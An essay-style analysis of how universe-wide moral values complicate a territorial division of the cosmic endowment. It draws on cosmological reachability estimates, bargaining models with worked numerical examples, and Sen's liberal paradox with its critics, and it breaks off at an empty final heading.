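# Universe-wide values as an obstacle to dividing the cosmic endowment

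## What dividing the cosmic endowment means and why it attracts support

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. People disagree deeply about how best to use it. Some want as many happy minds as physics allows, while others want human life much as it is now, without the cruelty. One proposal is a territorial settlement, in which the parties agree to give each value system its own region, and the people who hold those values use it as they see fit. This appeals to people because they don't have to agree on whose values are right. It works less well for universe-wide values, which events in any region can satisfy or frustrate, whoever owns it. A person who wants no suffering to exist anywhere would still object to suffering in other people's regions.

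Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives reasons to doubt that people will come to agree before the question becomes pressing. Nearly everyone today favours health and wealth, but largely because these help with almost any goal. Once people have plenty of both, they turn to what they value for its own sake, and they disagree about what that is. The more power they have to shape the world, the further apart their preferred outcomes become. For example, a life optimised for pleasure may be undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, which is a poor result for anyone who thinks a good life consists in satisfying preferences.

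### How much there is to divide

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the limit of what we can reach at 16.5 billion light years from Earth. Cosmologists call this boundary the event horizon, and no signal or ship that leaves now can ever arrive anywhere beyond it. The region inside it contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Ord estimates that the observable universe has around 400 billion galaxies, so more than 95% of it is already out of reach. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places the event horizon at a redshift of about 1.8 (redshift measures how far expansion has stretched a galaxy's light), and most of the galaxies in images like the Hubble Deep Field have already crossed it.

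The limit exists because space expands. Gravity holds the Milky Way and its neighbours together in the Local Group, which has about 55 galaxies, but the space between such groups stretches. A galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast, and the distance to it grows while light travels towards it. In the standard cosmological model, the expansion eventually becomes exponential, and distances between groups double every 12 billion years.

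It helps to measure the journey on a map that shows the galaxies at their present distances. In its first year a ray of light crosses one light year of the map. After one doubling, a year of travel takes it across only half a light year of the map, after another doubling a quarter, and so on. Even an endless journey adds up to a finite distance. With time in billions of years and distance in billions of light years, the sum is

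$$\int_0^\infty 2^{-t/12}\,dt = \frac{12}{\ln 2} \approx 17.3.$$

Space is currently expanding at a somewhat higher rate than it will in the long run, so Ord's full calculation gives a slightly lower figure of 16.5.

These are upper bounds, and the real endowment could be far smaller. A ship that sustains a tenth of the speed of light gets a tenth as far. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, it can reach only a thousandth as many galaxies, or about 20 million. Ord also notes that 98% of matter is either dark matter or thin gas between the galaxies, and nobody knows whether a civilisation could use it.

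The figures also depend on the assumption that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density, which is now in some doubt. *ΛCDM* (2025) cites results from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, a survey of millions of galaxies, which combined with other data give evidence of 3 to 4 standard deviations that dark energy varies. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Dark Energy in the DESI Era*, treat separating new physics from systematic errors in such data as an open problem. One group claimed in November 2025 that the expansion is already slowing; *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (2026) covers a rebuttal by Phil Wiseman of the University of Southampton and his colleagues. The debate continued, and by November 2026 Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, reported an eventual collapse of the universe as a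 remote possibility.

Ord considers some alternatives to the standard model of dark energy. If the expansion still accelerates forever, but not so strongly that it tears galaxies apart, the number of reachable galaxies stays finite and the situation is roughly the same. If the expansion stops accelerating and coasts, the limit disappears, though decaying matter and other civilisations would probably still cap what anyone could use. The case for dividing the endowment needs only an enormous stock of resources that different parties would use differently, so it doesn't depend on the exact number of reachable galaxies.

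### Dividing against fighting

The obvious alternative to a settlement is a contest in which the winner takes everything. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, compares the two with some simple numbers. Two equally matched parties each value total victory at 100 and total defeat at 0. Each has a 50% chance of winning, so the fight is worth 50 to each of them in expectation, and both should prefer any settlement that gives each side more than 50 for certain. (In Tomasik's own illustration the parties reach 60 each by haggling over which ecosystems to preserve and in what form, a compromise over content rather than territory.)

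Whether a plain division of territory beats 50 depends on how a party's satisfaction grows with its resources. If it grows with the square root, half the endowment gives a party $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 71%, of the satisfaction the whole would give. A sure 71 is better than a coin flip worth 50. Many ordinary wants have diminishing returns like this. Someone who needs a place to live cares a great deal about the first planet and hardly at all about the millionth. A party whose satisfaction is proportional to resources gets 50 either way, so its only reason to prefer the division is to avoid the losses from fighting.

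Some parties could even prefer fighting to dividing the resources. Tomasik imagines an agent who thinks the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. If $M$ is all the matter available, a brain built from half of it is worth $M^2/4$, whereas a 50% chance at all of it has an expected value of $M^2/2$, so this agent would gamble. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare, which is a guess, though a reasonable one about human beings.

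The losses from conflict strengthen the case for a deal. Tomasik gives the example of two evenly matched bull seals fighting over a harem of 100 cows. An even split would give each seal 50 cows, the same number he could expect on average from fighting, without the injuries. Tomasik also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that two states with perfect information should always prefer to negotiate a settlement that roughly reflects each side's odds of winning rather than go to war. States still go to war because they may disagree about who would win, and each has an incentive to bluff.

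A bargain that tracks each party's odds of winning a fight gives more to the strong. Each party measures its gains against a baseline of what would happen without an agreement, and that baseline is very low for a party that would lose nearly everything in a fight. The argument so far shows that a settlement can leave everyone better off than fighting would, but not that the shares are fair.

Tomasik thinks the endowment would be easiest to divide before anyone launches the first self-replicating probes, because negotiations between distant galaxies would take millions of years. Negotiating before launch would sacrifice little of the endowment, on Ord's figures. About three galaxies become unreachable every year, which is roughly one part in five billion of the total, so a million years of negotiation would lose about 0.02% of the endowment.

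### Wanting different things

Parties that want different resources can do much better than an even split of everything. Forethought gives several examples. One group may want rocky planets to live on, while another wants to preserve beautiful parts of the cosmos. Some people care especially about our own solar system, and others don't mind where their resources are. An impatient group could take what is available soon and leave the rest to people who are happy to wait. Even a very advanced society may not know whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy, so a party more willing to take risks could take the galaxies where this is uncertain.

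In the essay's most striking case, most people want a common-sense utopia, a future that is excellent by fairly ordinary moral standards. A smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing and so always have a use for more resources. If the majority gets the Milky Way and the utilitarians get every other accessible galaxy, both groups get a future very close to the best they could have.

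The Milky Way has roughly 100 to 400 billion stars, or at least ten for each of ten billion people, and it is hard to see what a common-sense utopia would lack with that much room. The utilitarians give up only one of about 20 billion galaxies. Neither side has much to complain about, even though the division looks very lopsided.

Forethought is cautious about how many real disagreements look like this one. Selfish wants usually take fewer resources to satisfy than moral ones, but not always. A person might want ever more shrines to his own image, or think 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as good as 1,000. Great wealth would also push people toward whichever of their wants are hardest to satisfy. Someone who wants a comfortable life might sign away the distant galaxies for very little today, but once very rich, the same person would already have that life and would bargain for the galaxies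 themselves. If the main parties all value resources in strict proportion to quantity and don't discount the future, MacAskill and Moorhouse think large mutual gains are unlikely, because the parties would mostly be competing for the same thing.

### A worked example with two parties

A small calculation shows where the gains come from. Split the endowment into near resources, around Earth, and far resources, in distant galaxies. The mundane party cares mostly about the near ones and the exotic party mostly about the far ones. Let $x$ be the share of near resources that the exotic party holds, and $y$ its share of far resources. The mundane party holds the rest. Their utilities are

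$$U_m = 100(1-x) + (1-y)$$

$$U_e = x + 100y$$

so each party values its favourite kind of resource 100 times as much as the other kind.

| Division | $x$ | $y$ | $U_m$ | $U_e$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split of both kinds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Each party gets all of its favourite kind | 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Each party gets all of the other kind | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mundane party takes everything | 0 | 0 | 101 | 0 |
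| Exotic party takes everything | 1 | 1 | 0 | 101 |

Under an equal split, the mundane party has half the near resources, worth 50 to it, and half the far ones, worth 0.5. If it trades its far resources for the other half of the near ones, it loses 0.5 and gains 50. The exotic party loses and gains the same amounts by giving up its near resources for the rest of the far ones. Each party's total rises from 50.5 to 100, only 1 less than it would have had from total victory.

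An even fight gives each party a 50% chance of 101, so its expected value to each is 50.5, the same as an equal split. Because these utilities are proportional to resources, splitting alone only saves the resources a fight would use up, and the whole gain of 49.5 comes from specialising. That gain is large enough that the mundane party would prefer a fight that used up no resources to full specialisation only if its chance of winning were above 100/101, or about 99%.

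Two standard formulas from bargaining theory give the specialised division when the baseline is an equal split. The Nash solution is the outcome with the largest product of the two parties' gains, here 49.5 × 49.5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain, which produces the same division because the parties are symmetrical. If the baseline is instead a fight that the exotic party has only a 1% chance of winning, the Nash solution gives that party about half of the far resources rather than all of them. The exotic party still gains a lot, rising from about 1 to about 51, but it ends up with less than the mundane party, which goes from 99.99 to roughly 100.5.

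The gain from specialisation also depends on the factor of 100. With a general weight $w$ in its place, an equal split gives each party $(w+1)/2$ and specialisation gives each $w$, a gain of $(w-1)/2$. When $w$ is 1, the parties have no preference between near and far, so the gain is zero. This is a simple case of Forethought's worry about parties competing for the same thing.

However large $w$ is, neither formula has a term for what the other party does with its share. $U_m$ depends on how much the mundane party holds, so that party scores 100 whether the distant galaxies fill up with happy minds or with torture chambers. Values like this are local, meaning that only what happens in their holder's own region can satisfy or frustrate them. The rise from 50.5 to 100 depends on both parties' values being local.

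## How a value reaches into other parties' regions

The mathematics of fair division usually assumes local values. *Fairly Dividing a Cake after Some Parts Were Burnt in the Oven* (2017) represents the shared resource as a cake with burnt parts that are bad for whoever receives them. In the simplest version, each person adds up the value of the parts they receive. A more general version lets a person's choice of slice depend on the other slices in the division, but not on who gets which slice. An objector does care who gets which slice, because whoever owns a region decides what happens there, and the objector objects to what happens in a region someone else owns.

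The political scientist Pelc draws a similar distinction between consumption tastes and moral tastes in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*. If one person likes blueberries and another likes raspberries, they can both gain by swapping because their tastes differ. The mundane and exotic parties trade near resources for far ones in the same way. Moral tastes, by contrast, concern what other people believe and do. Pelc argues that a vegetarian would rather have everyone share her view than have a perfect market for making deals with people who don't.

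A value can be moral and still be local. In another of Pelc's examples, a Jewish and a Christian colleague swap shifts so that each can keep their own holy days. Both have religious reasons for the swap, but neither wants to change how the other worships. A universe-wide value also needn't concern anyone's beliefs. Someone who wants no torture anywhere would not object to a region full of people who approve of torture but never practise it.

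### Objection and rivalry

A universe-wide value obstructs division only if the objector thinks the other party's use of a region is worse than leaving it empty. Suppose a utilitarian party shares the endowment with a party that wants to turn its galaxies into sculptures. The utilitarians would like to have those galaxies, but a sculpture is no better or worse for anyone's happiness than bare rock. The two parties are rivals for resources, so a settlement only has to decide how much each gets.

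Now suppose the sculptors' material is living animals in pain. The utilitarians would welcome the disaster, and they would pay to keep the galaxies out of the sculptors' hands. (A universe-wide value can also make another party's region better than empty space, as when the neighbours fill theirs with happy people for reasons of their own.)

Forethought describes two believers, Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but worship different gods. They have little to offer each other in trade, because no single act of worship serves both gods. They can still divide the endowment, each building temples in half the galaxies, if Annie thinks Bob's temples are merely wasteful. But if she thinks they are blasphemous, every temple Bob builds makes the settlement worse for her, however far away it is.

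Two faiths that claim the same holy site are ordinary rivals. Neither needs to care what the other builds in a distant galaxy. They disagree about where to draw a border, which any division of territory has to settle.

Such disputes may also be easier to settle than they look. The anthropologist Sosis, in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, argues that analysts confuse sacred lands with sacred spaces such as mosques and cemeteries. A sacred space has clear boundaries, and its holders generally can't split it. People's idea of a holy land is more abstract and may look little like the terrain, which leaves room to negotiate over the terrain. Sosis points out that Israeli governments had called Gaza eternally united with Israel since 1972, yet Israel transferred its governance to the PLO in 1993 and dismantled the settlements there in 2005.

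Even a shrine that nobody can split need not lead to war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, treats war as a lottery. If one side would win the shrine with probability $p$, and fighting destroys a fraction $d$ of its value, then war is worth $p(1-d)$ to that side. Drawing lots with the same odds is worth $p$, so both sides should prefer to draw lots. Powell sees the difficulty as the risk that the loser won't keep to the agreement.

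Some claimants would rather see the shrine in ruins than in the other faith's hands. They want the shrine for themselves, but they also object to the other faith having it, and giving them a different site won't remove that objection.

Philosophers call preferences about other people's lives "nosy", and some would leave them out when adding up what everyone wants. Objections to what happens in another party's region could be dismissed on the same grounds. Graham argues in *Are All Preferences Nosy?* that the case for leaving nosy preferences out has to appeal partly to the consequences of acting on them, and that every other preference shares some of the features that make nosy ones objectionable. For example, acting on a plain wish for more galaxies affects everyone else who wanted them.

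Even if a settlement gives an objection no weight, the objector still holds it. If the objector expects to do better by fighting, it has no reason to sign.

### Four forms of universe-wide value

An additive objection grows in proportion to how much of the objectionable thing exists. Someone with an additive objection to torture thinks two billion tortured minds are twice as bad as one billion. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, give an exact definition for views that count only welfare. A view is additive if it can write the value of a population $X$ as

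$$V(X) = \sum_w X(w)\,f(w)$$

where $X(w)$ is the number of lives at welfare level $w$, and $f(w)$ is what one such life contributes. The view objects to lives for which $f(w)$ is negative. Since no life's contribution depends on any other life, an additive objector can score each region separately and add up the scores. Halving the amount of torture halves the objection, so there is something to bargain over.

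An absolute objection is satisfied only if what it objects to exists nowhere. On this view, a single torture chamber in a remote galaxy is as bad as a universe full of them, so shrinking the other party's region doesn't help unless it removes the last torture chamber.

Proportional values concern the average or share of something across the whole universe. The standard example is average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by the average welfare of everyone in them. Suppose everyone in the mundane party's region has welfare 10, and an equal number of people in the exotic party's region have welfare 4. The people in the exotic region bring the universe's average down from 10 to 7. An average utilitarian would therefore prefer that region empty, even if everyone there is glad to be alive.

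If $n$ people with welfare $w$ join $N$ people whose average welfare is $c$, the average changes by

$$\frac{Nc + nw}{N+n} - c = \frac{n}{N+n}\,(w-c).$$

When $n$ is small compared with $N$, this is close to $n(w-c)/N$, which is proportional to $n$. The average utilitarian then behaves like someone with an additive objection to every life below the existing average. Tarsney and Thomas prove more generally that if the background population is large enough and nobody's choices affect it, average utilitarianism gives the same verdicts as a view on which a new life is an improvement only if its welfare is above the background average.

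They also argue that the real background is very large, since it may include past animals and distant aliens, and could plausibly outnumber everyone who will ever live in the part of the universe we can affect. If so, and if most of the background lives went badly, a region of moderately happy people would raise the average, and the objection would no longer apply.

When the background is small, however, a party that holds one galaxy out of 20 billion has almost no influence on the average, so an average utilitarian there would care almost entirely about what other parties do. But the other regions can't lower the average by more than $c-w$, no matter how many people they contain, whereas the harm under an additive objection has no such limit.

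A party with positional values wants to have more than others. Suppose two parties each care only about the size of their lead over the other. Every galaxy that one gains is then an equal loss for the other, so no swap can benefit both. A settlement could benefit both only by sparing them the losses of a fight. A positional party also objects to what others own regardless of how they use it, so promising to treat everyone in a region well doesn't help. The conflict can be resolved if the parties compete over different things, since one can have the most stars while the other has the most historic sites.

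### An additive objection in the two-party example

Suppose the mundane party has an additive objection to what the exotic party does with the far resources. Its utility becomes

$$U_m = 100(1-x) + (1-y) - ky$$

and the exotic party's remains $x + 100y$. The number $k$ is the cross-region weight. It measures how bad it would be for the mundane party, in units of that party's own utility, if the exotic party used all of the far resources. To keep the sums short, assume the mundane party doesn't mind what happens to the near resources that the exotic party holds. An empty universe scores 0.

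An equal split is now worth $50.5 - k/2$ to the mundane party, and full specialisation is worth $100 - k$. Specialising therefore changes its utility by

$$(100-k) - (50.5 - k/2) = 49.5 - k/2$$

which is a gain only if $k$ is below 99. Above that, the mundane party would rather keep its half of the far resources, for which it has almost no use, to stop the exotic party from having them.

The parties can still make a smaller swap. Starting from the equal split, let the mundane party gain an amount $a$ of the near resources and give up an amount $b$ of the far ones. The mundane party's utility changes by $100a - (1+k)b$, and the exotic party's by $100b - a$. Both are better off if

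$$\frac{a}{100} < b < \frac{100a}{1+k}.$$

Some $b$ satisfies this as long as $1+k$ is less than 10,000, so a swap can benefit both parties until $k$ reaches 9,999.

If $k = 999$, full specialisation would leave the mundane party 450 worse off than an equal split. If it instead gains the other half of the near resources and gives up only 4% of all the far ones, it gains 50 and loses 40, for a net gain of 10. Almost all of that loss comes from the objection. The exotic party loses 0.5 and gains 4, for a net gain of 3.5, though it gets 54% of the distant galaxies rather than all of them, as it had hoped.

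The table shows how the room for trade shrinks. The last column uses the Nash solution, with the equal split as the baseline.

| $k$ | Mundane party's gain from full specialisation | Most far resources it would give for the other half of the near ones | Far resources it gives under the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.5 | 0.5 (all it has) | 0.5 |
| 99 | 0 | 0.5 (all it has) | 0.25 |
| 999 | −450 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
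| 9,999 | −4,950 | 0.005 | no trade |

The Nash solution moves away from full specialisation when $k$ is about 49, well before the mundane party would reject full specialisation. When $k$ is above 9,999, the direction of trade reverses, and the mundane party would give up near resources to take back far ones. The exotic party values the far resources so highly that trading away all of the mundane party's near resources would get back less than 0.5% of the far ones.

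These limits depend on the factor of 100 in the original example. If we replace that factor with a general weight $w$, full specialisation benefits the mundane party as long as $k$ is below $w-1$, and some swap can benefit both parties as long as $k$ is below $w^2-1$. The more the parties differ in how they weigh near and far resources, the stronger an objection can be before it rules out a mutually beneficial trade.

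A $k$ of 99 is a mild objection to each galaxy, because it is spread over about 20 billion of them. The harm per galaxy is equivalent to losing one part in 20 billion of the near resources, which is 5 to 20 stars if the near resources are the Milky Way, with its 100 to 400 billion stars. Full specialisation therefore fails once keeping the exotic party out of a galaxy is worth more to the mundane party than 5 to 20 of its own stars. For the limit of 9,999, the threshold is 500 to 2,000 stars. Someone who thinks the exotic party will fill its galaxies with torture might well give up more stars than that.

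Like the formula, that conversion assumes that every near star is worth the same to the mundane party. A party with more stars than it needs could give up millions and hardly notice, so its willingness to give them up wouldn't show that $k$ was high.

However, satiation makes division harder in another way. Forethought points out that bads can outweigh goods on views where the value of goods has an upper limit and the badness of bads does not. A party with modest local wants and an additive objection is in this position. Once it has enough room, more nearby resources benefit it little, while its objection grows with every galaxy the other party uses.

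### Division compared with a lottery for everything

The parties could draw lots for the whole endowment instead of dividing it. Suppose that, to a party with additive values, controlling everything is worth $G$ and the other side controlling everything is worth $B$, which may be negative. A share $p$ of every kind of resource is then worth $pG + (1-p)B$ to that party, and so is a chance $p$ of controlling everything. In the example, an even draw gives the mundane party either 101 or $-k$, with an average of $50.5 - k/2$. An equal split also gives it $50.5 - k/2$.

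An additive objector therefore loses nothing by dividing rather than drawing lots. However, the objection deprives both parties of gains from trade. Without it, each party gets 49.5 through specialisation. At $k = 999$, the Nash solution gives the mundane party 22.5 and the exotic party only 2.25.

An absolute objection changes the comparison. A fixed penalty $L$ then replaces $ky$ and applies if the exotic party uses any far resources. With $L$ set to 999, an even draw is still worth −449 to the mundane party, but an equal split is now worth about −949 and full specialisation −899. Leaving the exotic party a single distant galaxy and nothing else would still be worth about −898. Any such division makes the full penalty certain, as defeat would, while the draw gives the mundane party an even chance of avoiding it.

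The exotic party expects 50.5 from the draw and 100 from full specialisation, so the two would disagree about whether to divide at all. They would agree on full specialisation only if the mundane party's local interests were large enough compared with its objection, because $100 - L$ is greater than $50.5 - L/2$ only when $L$ is below 99.

So far the lottery has cost nothing. A real fight has losses, which give parties with local values one more reason to divide.

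For an additive objector this can go the other way, because a war also destroys resources that the exotic party would have used objectionably. If the two parties are evenly matched and a war destroys a fraction $d$ of the endowment, the mundane party expects

$$(1-d)\left(50.5 - \frac{k}{2}\right)$$

from fighting. When $k$ is above 101, the term in brackets is negative. The mundane party then thinks an equal split is worse than an empty universe, and the more the war destroys, the better its score. At $k = 999$, a war that destroys a tenth of the endowment is worth about −404 to the mundane party. That beats both the equal split, at −449, and the swap worked out above, at −439.

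This holds only if the war does no harm beyond destroying resources. A war that killed the mundane party's own people, or caused great suffering, could easily be worse for that party than the split. The parties could also agree to leave a tenth of the endowment empty and divide the rest, which would give each what it expects from the war, without the deaths. Powell's reasoning therefore still applies, but the bargain has to leave some resources unused.

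With an absolute objection, destruction reduces the winner's prize but not the penalty, as long as the exotic party has something left to use. The mundane party now expects $50.5(1-d) - L/2$ from fighting and prefers full specialisation if $L$ is below $99 + 101d$. A war that destroyed half the endowment would raise this limit from 99 to 149.5. A destructive enough war can therefore make a moderate absolute objector prefer division again. A party with no local wants would still prefer to fight, because division gives it nothing and fighting gives it a chance $p$ of complete success, however destructive the war is.

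Drawing lots would spare both parties the fighting, but the loser would have to honour the result. A losing objector would have no territory, would face a universe full of what it most objects to, and would have strong reason to break its word if it could still fight. Division leaves each party with something to lose, but maintaining it may take substantial resources. Powell notes that states may choose war when they expect to lose more by deterring an attack over the long run than by trying to eliminate the threat. Parties that think each other's regions are worse than empty space have a lasting motive to attack, so they would probably have to devote resources to deterrence for as long as the division lasted.

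## Sen's theorem: why private spheres and mutual benefit can conflict

A territorial settlement is attractive because it lets each party decide what happens in its own region and leaves everyone better off than they would be without an agreement. These two aims can conflict when parties care about each other's regions.

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen began with a common complaint about majority rule. If you want pink walls in your house, you should be able to have them, even if most of your neighbours would prefer white. Sen proved that even a very weak form of this idea of a private sphere can conflict with the idea that an outcome everyone prefers is a better outcome.

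The theorem is about rules that take in everyone's preferences and use them to rank outcomes for society as a whole. Sen set three conditions for such a rule:

- Unrestricted domain (U): the rule works for every logically possible set of preferences.
- The Pareto principle (P): if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the rule ranks it higher.
- Minimal liberty (L): at least two people each have at least one pair of outcomes that is theirs to decide. Whichever of the two that person prefers, the rule ranks higher.

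No rule can meet all three conditions and always identify a best outcome, because for some sets of preferences the ranking is circular. Condition L has to cover at least two people. If only one person had a private sphere, the rule could copy that person's whole ranking, which would also satisfy the Pareto principle.

### Prude and Lewd

Sen's example has two people and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would rather nobody read it, and Lewd would enjoy it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave them motives in a retelling that John Holbo (2009), in *Lewd and Prude*, quotes. Lewd hopes the book will corrupt Prude, and wants this even more than to read it himself. Prude thinks the book would do less damage in his own hands than in Lewd's. Their full rankings are:

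| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

The circle takes three steps:

1. "Nobody reads" and "Prude reads" differ only in what Prude does. Prude would rather not read, so L puts "nobody reads" above "Prude reads".
2. "Lewd reads" and "nobody reads" differ only in what Lewd does. Lewd would rather read, so L puts "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads".
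3. Both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so P puts "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads".

Whichever outcome society picks, the rule ranks another one higher. Adding a fourth outcome in which both men read the book doesn't change this. Prude would rather not read a book that Lewd is reading anyway, so L ranks the new outcome below "Lewd reads".

The two private choices here share an outcome, but the conflict can arise even when they don't. Suppose Ann decides between $w$ and $x$, and Ben between $y$ and $z$. Ann's ranking, from best to worst, is $z, w, x, y$, and Ben's is $x, y, z, w$. Ann prefers $w$ to $x$, both prefer $x$ to $y$, Ben prefers $y$ to $z$, and both prefer $z$ to $w$, forming a cycle.

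The conflict doesn't depend on a libertarian idea of freedom either. The philosopher Philip Pettit defends a republican account, on which people are free when nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican*, argues that this freedom is formally so similar to Sen's condition L that it leads to a version of the same paradox.

### The same conflict between two regions

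Sen's example was about readers, but we can apply his argument to a divided universe. Suppose the exotic party wants to create minds unlike any human mind, and the mundane party finds such minds repugnant. The mundane party would most like no such minds to exist. If some must exist, it would rather have them in its own region, where it can watch them, than in the exotic party's. The exotic party would most like the mundane party to live alongside these minds and get used to them. Failing that, it would rather create them in its own region than have none.

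These rankings match those of Prude and Lewd. If each party decides what happens in its own region, the minds will exist only in the exotic party's region. Both parties would prefer them to exist only in the mundane party's region.

Parties with local values can't get into this position. A mundane party that cared only about its own region would never prefer the outcome that puts repugnant minds there. Once the borders are fixed and all values are local, each party can choose its favorite use of its region, and no other set of choices would be better for anyone. The theorem therefore doesn't threaten a settlement between such parties.

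Universe-wide values don't always cause this conflict. Suppose that in the earlier numerical example, starting from an equal split, the exotic party offers to leave some of its far resources unused in return for near ones. It wants more than 100 units of near resources for each unit of far resources it gives up, and 100 units of near resources are worth 10,000 to the mundane party. The deal can therefore benefit both only if the cross-region weight $k$ is above 10,000. If $k$ is lower, the mundane party may still hate what its neighbour does, but it can't make an offer that both sides would accept. Letting each party use its share freely then doesn't rule out any mutually beneficial deal.

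So Sen's theorem shows that, for any fixed set of private spheres, the parties could have preferences that lead to an outcome they all like less than some alternative. It doesn't show that territorial settlements fail, or even that they usually leave some mutual benefit unclaimed.

### Rights that their holders can waive

One way to avoid the conflict is to shrink the private sphere. The economists Hillinger and Lapham argued that liberalism makes no general presumption in favour of free choice when a person's choice affects other people's welfare. Sen replied in 1971 that such a liberalism would be an "empty box", because it would protect people's freedom only as long as nobody objected to what they did.

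A right to decide that lapses whenever someone else objects would protect even less in a divided universe, because a party that objects to a practice wherever it occurs is affected by what happens in every region. If the owners of regions had only this right, the settlement would protect only the practices that need no protection because nobody objects to them.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed a smaller change in 1974. In his system, rights are conditional, and people waive them when using them would leave them worse off. Prude has a right not to read the book, and he would like to use it to get "nobody reads". But if he refuses, Lewd will read it, which is the outcome Prude likes least. He does better by waiving his right and reading it himself. This removes the first step of the circle, and "Prude reads" ranks first.

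Sen objected that in Gibbard's system personal rights always lose to the Pareto principle when the two conflict. What people want for themselves gives way to what they want for others, and Sen found it hard to see why it always should. In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, Howard Chang (2000) replies that this happens only when the same person cares more about what he wants for others. Prude's wish not to read the book gives way to his own stronger wish to keep it from Lewd, and Chang argues that a liberal should let him order his own priorities.

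I think Chang has the better of this exchange, at least where settlements are concerned.

Under Gibbard's system, a party can't take away a neighbour's freedom just by objecting. The exotic party keeps its right to create strange minds until there is an outcome that both parties prefer.

The system depends on knowing what everyone really wants. Chang cites work by the economist Edi Karni showing that parties can manipulate it by cheating, and an objector would have a reason to exaggerate.

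### Trading rights by contract

Prude and Lewd could also make a deal in which Prude promises to read the book and Lewd promises not to. The political theorist Russell Hardin thought Sen "transparently wrong" to call the result illiberal, since the right to make contracts is among the most important liberal rights.

Ordinary trade supports Hardin's point because it has the same structure as Sen's example. Suppose Ann has an apple, Ben has an orange, and both would rather swap than keep their own fruit. Ann would rather keep her apple than give it away for nothing, and Ben would rather get the apple for nothing than give up his orange for it. If we treat each person's choice to keep or hand over their own fruit as private, these preferences form a circle like Prude and Lewd's, yet nobody thinks swapping fruit is illiberal.

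Sen replied that Prude or Lewd might refuse the deal because he believes people should mind their own business. Chang answers that the two then don't both prefer "Prude reads" once we count all their values, so the Pareto principle doesn't favour it. Sen wanted to keep the conflict by defining the Pareto principle in terms of happiness rather than choice. But it is hard to see why anyone should regret losing a benefit that one of the supposed beneficiaries turned down.

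Sen's other reply was that the contract would be hard to enforce. Lewd can hand over the book, but he can't make sure that Prude reads it. The problem is easier to see in the version with two regions if we add a fourth outcome, in which both regions contain the strange minds. The mundane party likes this outcome least and the exotic party likes it best. Each cell gives the mundane party's ranking, then the exotic party's, with 1 as the best.

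| | Exotic party creates none | Exotic party creates some |
|---|---|---|
| Mundane party hosts some | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| Mundane party hosts none | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

The contract is the top left cell, but each party does better by breaking it, whatever the other does. The mundane party gains by hosting none, and the exotic party gains by creating some. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without enforcement they end up in the bottom right cell, which both like less than the contract.

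Chang treats enforcement as a practical matter that doesn't affect whether the trade would be good, which is fair if the question is which outcome is best. But parties deciding whether to sign need to know whether the other side will comply, and a promise about what happens inside a region is hard to check without letting outsiders in. So the contract may require each party to give up some of the privacy that made having its own region attractive.

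Some people also doubt that anyone should enforce such contracts. A commenter on Holbo's post points out that if Lewd breaks his promise and refuses to pay a penalty, the state will eventually have to use force against a man for reading a book. The commenter also compares the deal to paying drug addicts to be sterilised. Holbo replies that a liberal state can enforce some foolish contracts and still rule out the worst, such as selling oneself into slavery.

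Sen concluded that the Pareto principle should sometimes give way. A government could act on that by refusing to recognise Prude and Lewd's contract. But if everyone with any power is a party to the settlement, nobody outside it can block a deal they all want. The parties would have to commit in advance to a rule that nobody can sell certain rights.

### Rights as limits on the options

The philosopher Robert Nozick thought Sen had misunderstood what rights do. On Nozick's view, Lewd's right to read the book means that the choice is Lewd's, not that "Lewd reads" is a better outcome for society than "nobody reads". People use their rights as they like, which settles some facts about the world, and society can rank only the options that remain. Rights then no longer contribute to the ranking, so there is no circle.

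In *Liberty, Preference, and Choice* (1985), Sugden also argues that Sen's theorem rests on a misleading picture of liberty. Mihai Ungureanu goes further, arguing that Sen's framework cannot represent Nozick's kind of rights. But he thinks Nozick's answer to Sen is inconsistent with Nozick's own theory of natural rights.

A territorial settlement fits Nozick's picture well because it gives each party control of a region without ranking the ways the party might use it. The settlement is therefore coherent, but the parties can still miss out on a mutual benefit. In the table above, each party uses its rights as Nozick allows, and they reach an outcome that both like less than another. *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights* (Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2008) notes that several versions of Sen's conflict return when theorists describe rights as the moves open to each player in a game.

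Nozick's view also leaves open who should have which rights. Suzumura and Yoshihara give the example of a smoker and a non-smoker who share a train compartment. The smoker most wants to smoke alone, but would rather smoke in company than not at all. The non-smoker most wants to stay in clean air, but would rather leave than sit in the smoke. If the train company gives the smoker a right to smoke, the smoker lights up and the non-smoker leaves. If it gives the non-smoker a right to clean air, nobody smokes. Both arrangements give people rights and let them choose freely, so the company can't decide between them on the basis of freedom of choice alone.

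The parties to a settlement face the same decision. They could give the exotic party a right to create strange minds in its own region, or give the mundane party a right to a universe without them. Drawing borders around regions assumes the first right, which the mundane party disputes. The mundane party is also worse off than the non-smoker, who could change compartments, because it has no other universe to move to.

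### Disregarding preferences about other people's conduct

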